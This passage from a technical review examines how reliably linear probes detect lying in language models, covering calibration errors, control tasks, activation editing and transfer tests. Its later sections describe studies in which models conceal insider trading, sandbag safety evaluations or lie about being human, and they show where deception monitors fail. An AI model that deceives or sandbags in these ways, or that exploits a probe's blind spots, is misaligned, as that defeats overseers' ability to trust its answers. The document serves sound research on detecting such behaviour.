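The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, which is 1 bit for a label that is "lie" half the time. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the activation. A real probe's average loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R). If the loss is 0.3 bits on balanced labels, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the label. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the best probe one can train,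 however complex.

A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't hold more information about the label than the text does. If different texts always produce different activations, one could in principle recover the text from the activations, so they can't hold less either. Researchers who used a perfect probe to measure this information would therefore learn about language but nothing about the model.

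Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts give different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved this for the standard kind of text-generating transformer. They showed that, under mild conditions on training, the probability that two different prompts share a final activation is zero. They found no such pair in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm recovered exact prompts from the activations at a single layer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the proof treats activations as real numbers, whereas computers round them. It also sketches an extension of the result to the model's output probabilities. If the extension holds, an ideal probe has no more information than an ideal text-only detector.

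Real detectors aren't ideal. Xu and colleagues gave the example of intercepted military messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't do it. Xu and colleagues proposed measuring usable information instead, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) writes as

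I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V is the set of allowed classifiers. The first term is the lowest average loss that any of them reaches without X, and the second is the lowest with X. If V includes every function, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information.

In the toy data with the swapped labels, each two-dimensional activation determines its label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best linear classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 to every activation, so the linear usable information is 0. If a later layer computes the third entry from the first two, a linear classifier can separate the groups, and the linear usable information rises to 1 bit.

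In a related proposal, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes the procedure with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed, using one bit per yes-or-no label. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat.

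Suppose there are 1,000 labels to encode, and the first 100 take 100 bits. At layer A, the next 400 take 0.2 bits each and the last 500 take 0.1 each, for a total of 230 bits. At layer B, the probe learns more slowly, so the middle 400 take 0.8 bits each and the total is 470. The two probes end up equally good, but the shorter code shows that the concept is easier to learn from layer A.

Both proposals answer the objection that activations add nothing to the text. The model has already done some of the computation, and a simple probe can benefit from it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study ease of extraction, and their results illustrate why. They compared BERT, an early language model, with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Basque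 and several others, BERT's estimate was lower than fastText's, although their theory implies that the true amount can't be lower. The probes hadn't learned enough from the available examples.

Usable information and description length don't solve the earlier problem. If lies are longer than true statements and text length is easy to read from the activations, a probe that detects text length will score very well on both measures.

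### A probe as a statistical estimate

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) describes similar results for language models. For example, a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews from a BERT model with random weights.

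One proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure error. For an ordinary linear probe, the question is which label goes with an activation, the allowed explanations are weighted sums of the activation's components, and the error is a classification loss. Researchers would also need a null hypothesis, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, and an argument that no other allowed explanation fits the data equally well.

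A null hypothesis for a probe might be that its accuracy would be just as high if the model had learned nothing. To test this, researchers randomise the model's weights B times, train a fresh probe each time, and compute

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Méloux and colleagues used 100 random models. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random models. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly from those on the random models. Probes on the random models do well because the words carry much of the information, and enough of it remains after passing through random layers.

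A probe that fails this test may still make a good filter, but the test is more revealing for a lie probe. A random model has no beliefs, so if a probe separates "lies" from honest answers just as well on its activations, the score is no evidence that the probe detects belief. The probe may have picked up the wording of the instruction to lie. Méloux and colleagues suggest random rotations of the activations as a null that takes little compute, but it would be useless here because a newly fitted linear probe with the usual penalty scores exactly the same after a rotation. Shuffling the labels tests for memorisation but not for whether the probe relies on wording.

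Researchers also often try every layer and report the best one. If they test 32 layers at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%. Results at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but the best layer still has to be evaluated on a fresh test set.

An interval shows how far an estimate might be from the true value. If a probe flags 10 of 1,000 honest answers, its estimated false positive rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The direction w also needs an uncertainty estimate, which researchers can get by refitting the probe on resampled data and checking whether it points the same way and labels new cases the same way. Both measures cover only sampling error within one kind of data, so they don't show how the probe would perform on other kinds of conversations.

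Identifiability means that only one of the allowed explanations fits best. More data of the same kind can't provide it, because probes A and B would stay tied on a million examples in which lies are always longer. A penalty on the weights selects a single probe, but the choice then depends on the penalty, and Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report such restrictions as assumptions. More varied tests can help. In their simplest example, a system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that mentions only the first node predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only the second. Forcing the first node to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which refutes the explanation that mentions only the second node. For lie probes, the equivalent is to collect cases where lying occurs without its correlates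 or vice versa, or to edit the activations.

Méloux and colleagues call their framework tentative and say that beating a random model is a low bar. When applied to probes, the framework mostly shows how much information is missing from an accuracy figure alone.

### Thresholds and rare lies

A user who acts on a probe's flags also depends on its threshold. Apollo Research reported that its lie probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. When the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work for *Did you lie?*, it could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores an answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should have been the score that only 1% of honest answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the calibration answers and used the score that 1% of those tokens exceed. Correcting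 this reduced the share of lies caught on Apollo's role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

Pooling can make a threshold too low when answers differ in length. For example, a set of honest answers might contain 98 with 200 tokens each, every token scoring below 1, and two with five tokens each, every token scoring 3. The short answers supply only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so the pooled threshold falls below 1 and the probe flags both, which is already 2% of the answers. The institute adds that Apollo's own researchers had found the choice of threshold highly unstable, with small changes, such as using a different layer, causing large changes in the share of lies caught.

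How much a flag is worth also depends on how common lies are. Let π be the share of answers that are lies, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. By Bayes' rule,

P(lie | flag) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, so that 100,000 answers contain 100 lies and 99,900 honest answers.

| Assumed rates | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
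|---|---|---|---|
| t = 96%, f = 1% | 96 | 999 | 96 / 1,095 = 8.8% |
| t = 73.2%, f = 1% | 73.2 | 999 | 73.2 / 1,072.2 = 6.8% |
| t = 73.2%, f = 5% | 73.2 | 4,995 | 73.2 / 5,068.2 = 1.4% |

With the correction, the probe catches almost a quarter fewer dishonest answers, but the share of flags that are correct falls by only two percentage points. That share would fall much further if the false positive rate were 5% instead of 1%, and such a shift is easy to miss. The institute set its probes' thresholds to flag 1% of answers in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and replies, and the rate could be higher or lower on other kinds of conversation. For a flag to be right half the time at t = 73.2%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.07%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 4,100 honest answers with no false alarms.

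A logistic probe's probability has the same weakness. The toy probe gave the activation (5, 3) an 88% probability of being a lie, or odds of about 7.4 to 1, but half its training examples were lies. If the odds are right for that mixture, the probability falls to about 0.7% when only one answer in 1,000 is a lie.

### When a detector adds information and when it adds doubt

These formulas allow a more exact answer to the complaint that an added module increases uncertainty. A flag multiplies the odds of a lie by t/f, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). If t equals f, both factors are 1 and the detector gives no information. If they differ and the user knows both rates, the detector reduces uncertainty on average. With one lie in 1,000, t = 73.2% and f = 1%, the average uncertainty about whether an answer is a lie falls by about a third, from 0.0114 bits to 0.0074.

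For a flagged answer, however, uncertainty goes up. Before the flag, the user was 99.9% sure that the answer was honest. The flag lowers this to about 93%, which raises the uncertainty from 0.0114 bits to 0.36. Someone who looks only at flagged answers will find that the detector has made them less certain, even though it has helped them find which answers to check.

A probe's flag can be uninformative when the user doesn't know the probe's error rates. Suppose that on a new kind of conversation, a probe is equally likely to have t = 80% and f = 20%, or t = 20% and f = 80% because its direction has flipped. On average, it then flags half the lies and half the honest answers, so a flag shouldn't change the user's estimate of whether an answer is a lie.

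A user who relies on the wrong rates can end up worse off than with no detector. Suppose investigating an answer costs 1 unit and catching a lie is worth 20, so an investigation is worthwhile if the chance of a lie is above 5%. Without a detector, the user investigates nothing and breaks even. A user who believes that t = 73.2% and f = 1% investigates every flag and expects to gain about 390 units per 100,000 answers. If f is really 5%, investigating every flag loses about 3,600 units instead. A user who knew the true rate would ignore the flags and lose only the cost of running the probe.

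At these prices, investigating flags pays only if the probe flags fewer than about 14 of every 1,000 honest answers. A calibration test with 10 false alarms in 1,000 honest answers can't establish that, because the confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18 per 1,000. That interval also applies only to conversations like those in the test.

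## Experiments on whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even exact error rates for a probe don't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads, so a larger test set won't help. Researchers have instead trained probes where there was nothing to find, to see how well they would score anyway, and edited activations to see whether the model's output changed.

### Probes trained on meaningless labels

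Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model and how much from the probe's own learning. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using a standard set of 45 tags such as "singular noun". For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, because they didn't exist when it was trained, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising the tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

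| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network learned the random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags. Selectivity could also change the conclusion about which layer better represents part of speech. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang thought the first layer might simply make it easier to recognise the word.

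Pimentel and colleagues objected that a control task rewards pure memorisation, unlike a real language task. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in a control task it always has the same tag. A probe that is bad at memorising each word's tag could still perform other computations that the model never did.

A similar control for a lie probe might assign a random label to each city in the training questions. A probe that learned those labels would be recognising cities. However, this control would miss a probe that distinguishes lies from honest answers by their length, because length doesn't predict the random labels and the probe's selectivity would be high. High selectivity rules out only one alternative explanation, memorisation, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research for AI safety, goes too far in treating it as a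 sign that the activations genuinely encode the concept.

Researchers have continued to use control tasks on models newer than ELMo. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one for part-of-speech tags, similar to Hewitt and Liang's. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to activations from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predicted whether patching in such an activation would succeed. Success was more common early in the reasoning, so a probe might have scored well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average AUROC difference was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

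Control tasks are thus an established check for memorisation, though a few examples can't show how many researchers use them. Comparison with randomly initialised models is less established. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces this comparison to early work on probing, but still argued in late 2025 that researchers should adopt it generally.

### Information the task doesn't need

A probe can pass these controls and find information that is in the activations, but the model may still not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to read tense from the networks' sentence vectors.

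The probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, in which tense varied, it was right 82.9% of the time. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it can't have succeeded by memorising verbs. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that both networks started with. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which was still better than guessing and about equal between the two.

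Ravichander and colleagues also built a controlled artificial task. The network received two strings of letters and had to decide whether they began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with shorter vectors retained less of this information, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when their vectors have spare capacity.

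These experiments show that a probe can score highly on information the model doesn't use, but they don't show how often this happens. The networks were small and did one narrow task, which let researchers design data in which tense was irrelevant. A language model predicts the next word of any text, and almost any property of the text will help predict some next word. Researchers therefore can't easily find information that a language model never needs, and have to test whether it uses a particular piece of information in a particular place.

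### Editing an activation

An intervention on a probe's direction usually goes like this:

1. Train the probe and take its direction w.
2. Run the model on a new input up to the chosen layer.
3. Edit the activation, either by removing what it contains along w or by adding or subtracting a multiple of w.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and compare the output with that of an unedited run.
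5. Repeat with a control edit, such as removing a random direction.

Removing a direction means subtracting the activation's projection onto it:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

In the toy example, w was (1, 0.5). The lie (4, 6) has w·h = 7, and w·w is 1.25, so we subtract 7/1.25 = 5.6 times w and get (−1.6, 3.2). The honest answer (0, 4) ends up at the same point. The other lie, (6, 2), and the other honest answer, (2, 0), both move to (0.4, −0.8). After the edit, no classifier could separate these lies from these honest answers. Real activations have thousands of entries, and the same information may lie along many directions, so removing one direction is rarely enough to erase it.

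### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by repeating the removal. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and continued until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. If BERT relied on the property at that point in the network, its predictions should get worse.

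Any large edit can make a model's predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Without any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, which is high because in this version of the test its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
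|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is convincing. Removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy at predicting words by 32 percentage points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. When Elazar and colleagues gave the part of speech back as an extra input and retrained the final step, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so losing that information was enough to explain the drop. By contrast, a probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information.

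Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that grammatical relations also matter for word prediction is doubtful. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions did almost as much harm. Putting the relations back restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the removal had taken out other information too. In a second test that hid the word, as BERT's training does, accuracy was 4.7% whether the relations or random directions were removed, which by Elazar and colleagues' own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the relations.

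The hidden-word test also qualifies the result for phrase boundaries. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% when information about phrase starts was removed and to 56.2% when information about phrase ends was removed, slightly more than after random removal. BERT may therefore make a little use of phrase boundaries when guessing a missing word. The edit also came after the last layer, and earlier layers could already have used the boundaries. A finding that the model doesn't use a property therefore applies only to the computation from the edited layer onwards, and only on this task.

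Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt the model's performance. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries alone refutes the idea that a model must use whatever a probe can read.

### Moving a model's judgement of truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied probes for truth, which is closer to what a lie detector needs to detect. They trained the probes on activations from Meta's LLaMA-2 models as the models processed simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They then tested whether editing activations along a probe's direction would change how the model labelled statements on another subject. The prompt gave two statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third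 for the model to label. When the third statement was false, they added the probe's direction to activations near the end of the statement. They chose the size of the edit so that the probe would score the average false statement, once edited, the same as the average true one.

They measured the effect as a fraction. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. Then

effect = (D for edited false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

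Suppose, with invented numbers, that D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and that the edit raises the average for false statements to 0.37. The effect is this rise divided by the original gap between true and false statements, or 0.77/1.0 = 0.77. An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled the edited false statements TRUE as confidently as real true ones.

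Marks and Tegmark compared an ordinary logistic probe with a "mass-mean" probe, whose direction runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. The figures below are for edits that push false statements towards TRUE.

| Training statements | Probe | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.58 |
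| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but on the 13B model one probe's direction had nearly six times the effect of the other's. A logistic probe's direction is the one that best separates true from false statements, which may not be the direction in which the activations move when a statement's truth changes.

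Suppose two true statements have the activations (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (−3, −2). Changing a statement from false to true adds (2, 0), while something else, perhaps the subject matter, moves the activations along the diagonal (1, 1). The probe that separates true from false most widely uses the direction (1, −1), which ignores the diagonal movement. If we push the false statement (1, 2) along that direction until its probe score matches that of the true statements, it reaches (2, 1), which is unlike any of the data. If we instead add the difference between the true and false averages, it reaches (3, 2), the activation of an actual true statement. For a later layer that reads only the first entry, the first edit changes the input by 1 and the second changes it by 2. Editing along a probe's direction can therefore have a weak effect even if the model uses the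 concept, because the direction is a poor one to edit along.

The last two rows of the table show the opposite problem, with probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on non-factual text ending in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes were poor at telling true statements from false ones, and on some sets did worse than guessing. But editing along the mass-mean direction still moved the model's verdicts by about 0.7. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so raising "likely" may well have the same result as raising "true". Repeating the edits on statements with "not" would help separate the two effects, because the correlation in those statements is −0.89.

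A newer study, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), found different probes most effective. It tested several kinds of truth probe by intervention, in 48 combinations of model and dataset. It counted an edit as successful only if the edit met separate criteria for manipulating the output and for keeping the effect local. The probe based on a difference in averages had the weakest effect overall and was consistently weak across the combinations, while two more elaborate probes did best. The studies used different models, statements and criteria, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. For now, a researcher can't assume that a method that finds a causal direction in one model will find one in another.

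### How a successful edit can mislead

Even when an edit changes the output exactly as predicted, it may do so through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with an edit called patching. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, A and B, that differ in one concept, and replaces what B's activation contains along a direction v with what A's contains:

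patched B = B + (v·A − v·B) v

where v has length 1. Suppose activations have two entries. The first differs between the inputs, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but would change the output if it weren't. Let A be (1, 0) and B be (−1, 0), and let v be (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two entries equally. Then v·A − v·B = √2, and

patched B = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, so the output changes. Editing along v affects the output only through this entry, which never responds to the concept. v responds to the concept through a different entry, which has no effect on the output. In this example, the edit has therefore created a pathway that the model did not already have, even though the two results together make it look as if v carried the concept to the output.

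Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a real model, on a task that requires tracking the positions of names in a sentence. They searched for a direction that would change the answer when patched, and found one in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the task, according to earlier work. They also link the problem to editing facts in a model's weights. Such edits can succeed even where the weights don't store the fact, which fits the idea that the edits open a dormant route.

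Probes usually attach to the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think such illusions are less likely. A probe fitted only to labels is also somewhat protected, because nobody chose its direction for its effect on the output. That protection weakens if researchers try many layers and edit strengths and report the combination that works. Comparing edited activations with ordinary ones therefore helps. In the example, no ordinary activation has a second entry of 1, so the edit would fail the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues, which requires edits that the model's training has prepared it for.

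An edit that leaves the output unchanged can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which several pathways could each produce the same behaviour. When researchers remove the pathway the model was using, another takes over and the output stays the same. A null result is more convincing if the experimenter has looked for such backups.

### What preference training does to toxicity

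Toxicity is a useful test case for the whole procedure because researchers used a probe to find parts of a model that seemed responsible for toxic text, and others then checked how much those parts explained.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, a small language model with 24 layers. They trained a linear probe on 90% of 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe read the last layer's activations, averaged over all tokens, and classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly.

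Next they looked for parts of the network that write in the probe's direction. An MLP's output is a sum

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

with one term per neuron. The vector vᵢ is a fixed part of the model's weights, and the number mᵢ depends on the input. Lee and colleagues took the 128 neurons whose vectors pointed most nearly in the same direction as the probe. When they checked which words these vectors made more likely, they mostly found insults, swear words and sexual terms.

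They then let the model continue 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, gave the continuations an average score of 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of the probe's direction at the last layer reduced the score to 0.245, and subtracting the vector of one toxic neuron reduced it to 0.305. Both edits made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

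This shows that the direction can control toxic output, but at the last layer hardly any computation is left. The logit of a word depends on how well the word's own vector matches the activation, so subtracting the probe's direction lowers the logits of the words that match it best, which were swear words. For example, the original model continued the prompt "Holy" with a swear word, but after Lee and colleagues subtracted the single neuron's vector, it continued with "Cow". The edit may work largely by suppressing particular words, so it doesn't show that earlier layers use a concept of toxicity to determine the output.

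Lee and colleagues also studied what changes when developers train a model to be less toxic. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of continuations and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. After training on up to 24,576 such pairs, the toxicity score was 0.208. The weights, including the vectors of the toxic neurons, had barely changed. But on the same prompts those neurons were much less active, because small changes throughout the earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the region that triggers them. They concluded that the training bypasses the toxic neurons without removing them. To check this, they made a few of these neurons easier to trigger, and toxicity returned to about its original level.

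That check shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that quieting them made the trained model less toxic. The design is also somewhat circular, because Lee and colleagues used the probe to steer the model when generating the toxic half of each training pair. Training against those examples might be expected to act along the probe's direction.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They trained a new probe for each model, with accuracies above 91%, and picked the 256 neurons that best matched the probe. In the model before DPO, they set those neurons' activity to its average level after DPO. If quieting the toxic neurons explained the improvement, this change alone should produce most of it. The toxicity scores in the table come from Detoxify, another automated detector,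 so they aren't directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons set to DPO levels | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Probe's direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Four groups of neurons set to DPO levels | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

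In GPT-2 Medium, the toxic neurons account for 24% of the improvement, calculated as (0.545 − 0.465)/(0.545 − 0.210). In Gemma, they account for 2.5%. A narrower set of neurons, chosen because their vectors favoured toxic words, accounts for less, between 0.4% and 20%.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO had slightly changed neurons throughout the model. After training, a little over half of them wrote less in the probe's toxic direction and the rest wrote more, with a small net reduction. A search for toxic neurons would miss some of the neurons that help. For example, a neuron whose vector points away from the toxic direction reduces toxicity by becoming more active. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether their vectors pointed towards or away from the toxic direction and whether their activity was positive or negative before training. Lee and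 colleagues had considered only neurons with positive activity whose vectors pointed towards the toxic direction.

Setting all four groups of neurons to their DPO levels reproduced about 85% of the improvement in Llama and 94% in Gemma. It exceeded DPO's improvement in the other two models, probably because Yang and colleagues left out the neurons that DPO had moved the other way. The edited models also scored somewhat worse on continuing ordinary Wikipedia sentences.

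In Gemma, subtracting the probe's own direction achieved 94% of DPO's improvement, while the 256 neurons that best matched that direction achieved 2.5%. In the other three models, subtracting the direction achieved between 50% and 70%. So the probe had found a direction that affects the output in all four models. The mistake was to then assume that the neurons most similar to the direction must be responsible for the change. Many neurons can each contribute a little along a direction that none of them matches closely.

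Yang and colleagues still relied on the probe to decide which neurons were helpful, so they also tried a version of their final editing method without the probe. At one of the settings they tried, this version brought toxicity to between 0.162 and 0.258 across the four models, close to the results of DPO. Their account of many small changes therefore doesn't depend entirely on the probe identifying toxicity correctly.

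### How far each design can take a claim about the model

These experiments bear on different claims that people draw from a good probe score: that the probe predicts the label, that the concept is decodable, that the model uses the concept, and that the concept is the model's own belief or intention.

| Design | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Control task | The probe predicts the label without relying on memorisation. The concept may be decodable, if the test data also break up its correlates. |
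| Training on a task that doesn't need the information | The information can be decodable without being used. |
| Removing a property, with random removal as a control | The later layers use the property, or something removed along with it, on this task. |
| Shifting activations along a truth direction | The direction affects the model's verdicts. Use of truth itself follows only if likelihood and similar correlates don't explain the effect. |
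| Subtracting a toxicity direction at the last layer | The direction can control which words the model writes. |
| Setting chosen neurons to their levels after training | Those neurons account for a measured share of the change in behaviour. |

None of these experiments establishes that a probe has found what the model believes. Marks and Tegmark come closest, because their prompt asks the model to label statements TRUE or FALSE, so they know how an edit should change the answers of a model that is trying to be correct. But they acknowledge that their statements can't distinguish truth from related properties such as "commonly believed". An edit that only made the model more likely to output the word TRUE would also pass their test.

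Repeating the edits on a model instructed to lie could rule this out. Honest and lying models give opposite answers from the same beliefs, so an edit that makes a false statement look true should switch the honest model's label from FALSE to TRUE and the lying model's from TRUE to FALSE. An edit that only favours the word TRUE would push both models towards TRUE. The experimenter would need to check on the unedited runs that the model was following the instruction to lie.

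## Tests on kinds of lie and harm the probe was not trained on

A probe that detects lying should also work on kinds of lie that were not in its training data. A probe that has instead learned a correlate of lying, such as the wording of an instruction, should fail when that correlate is missing. Transfer tests therefore give some evidence about what a probe detects, without editing the model's activations. They are also closer to how people would use a lie detector, because nobody can collect training examples of every lie a model might tell.

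### Probes trained on instructions

Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes failed an early transfer test in 2023, when Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to the sentences. In the same year, Zou and colleagues published a different kind of training data, in which the statement stays the same and the instruction changes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how researchers turn such pairs into a deception probe:

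1. Take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Feed it to the model as if it were the model's own reply, after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person. Then do the same with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
3. Save the activations at every token of the reply except the last five.
4. Train a logistic probe to predict which of the two instructions the model had received.

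Because step 3 drops the last tokens, the probe is trained on activations from "The blue whale is the", before the sentence is true or false. The words of the reply are identical in both cases, so only the instruction can make the activations differ. This rules out some correlates, including the length of the answer. But the model hasn't lied in any of these examples, or even written the sentence, so the method depends heavily on spontaneous deception producing similar activations.

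In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using either instruction pairs or responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, although the threshold correction described earlier lowers this on the role-playing test.

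Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called probes promising but not yet good enough to serve as a robust defence. One problem is false alarms, since the 1% false-alarm rate applies only to ordinary chat. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Flagging a story is a false alarm because a model that writes one on request isn't asserting the false sentences in it. Levy had already concluded in 2024 that detectors based on Zou and colleagues' data mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

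Natarajan and colleagues also ran the standard instruction-pair probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten deception datasets. AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with the highest score on a game in which the model had to convince the user of a falsehood. On sandbagging it was 0.518, hardly better than guessing, while Apollo had reported at least 0.96. The studies used different models and layers, so we can't tell what caused the gap. But a good result on one model doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

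### Liars' Bench

In late 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. As *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes it, the responses come from four models and seven datasets, and the models wrote all of them themselves. The datasets differ in what the model lies about and why. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) defines four of them:

| Dataset | Situation | What counts as a lie |
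|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model must convince the user of something about itself, for example that it is human. | A claim that contradicts what it otherwise says about itself |
| Gender Secret | Training has taught the model the user's gender, and its instructions are to keep it secret. | Denying knowledge that it shows elsewhere |
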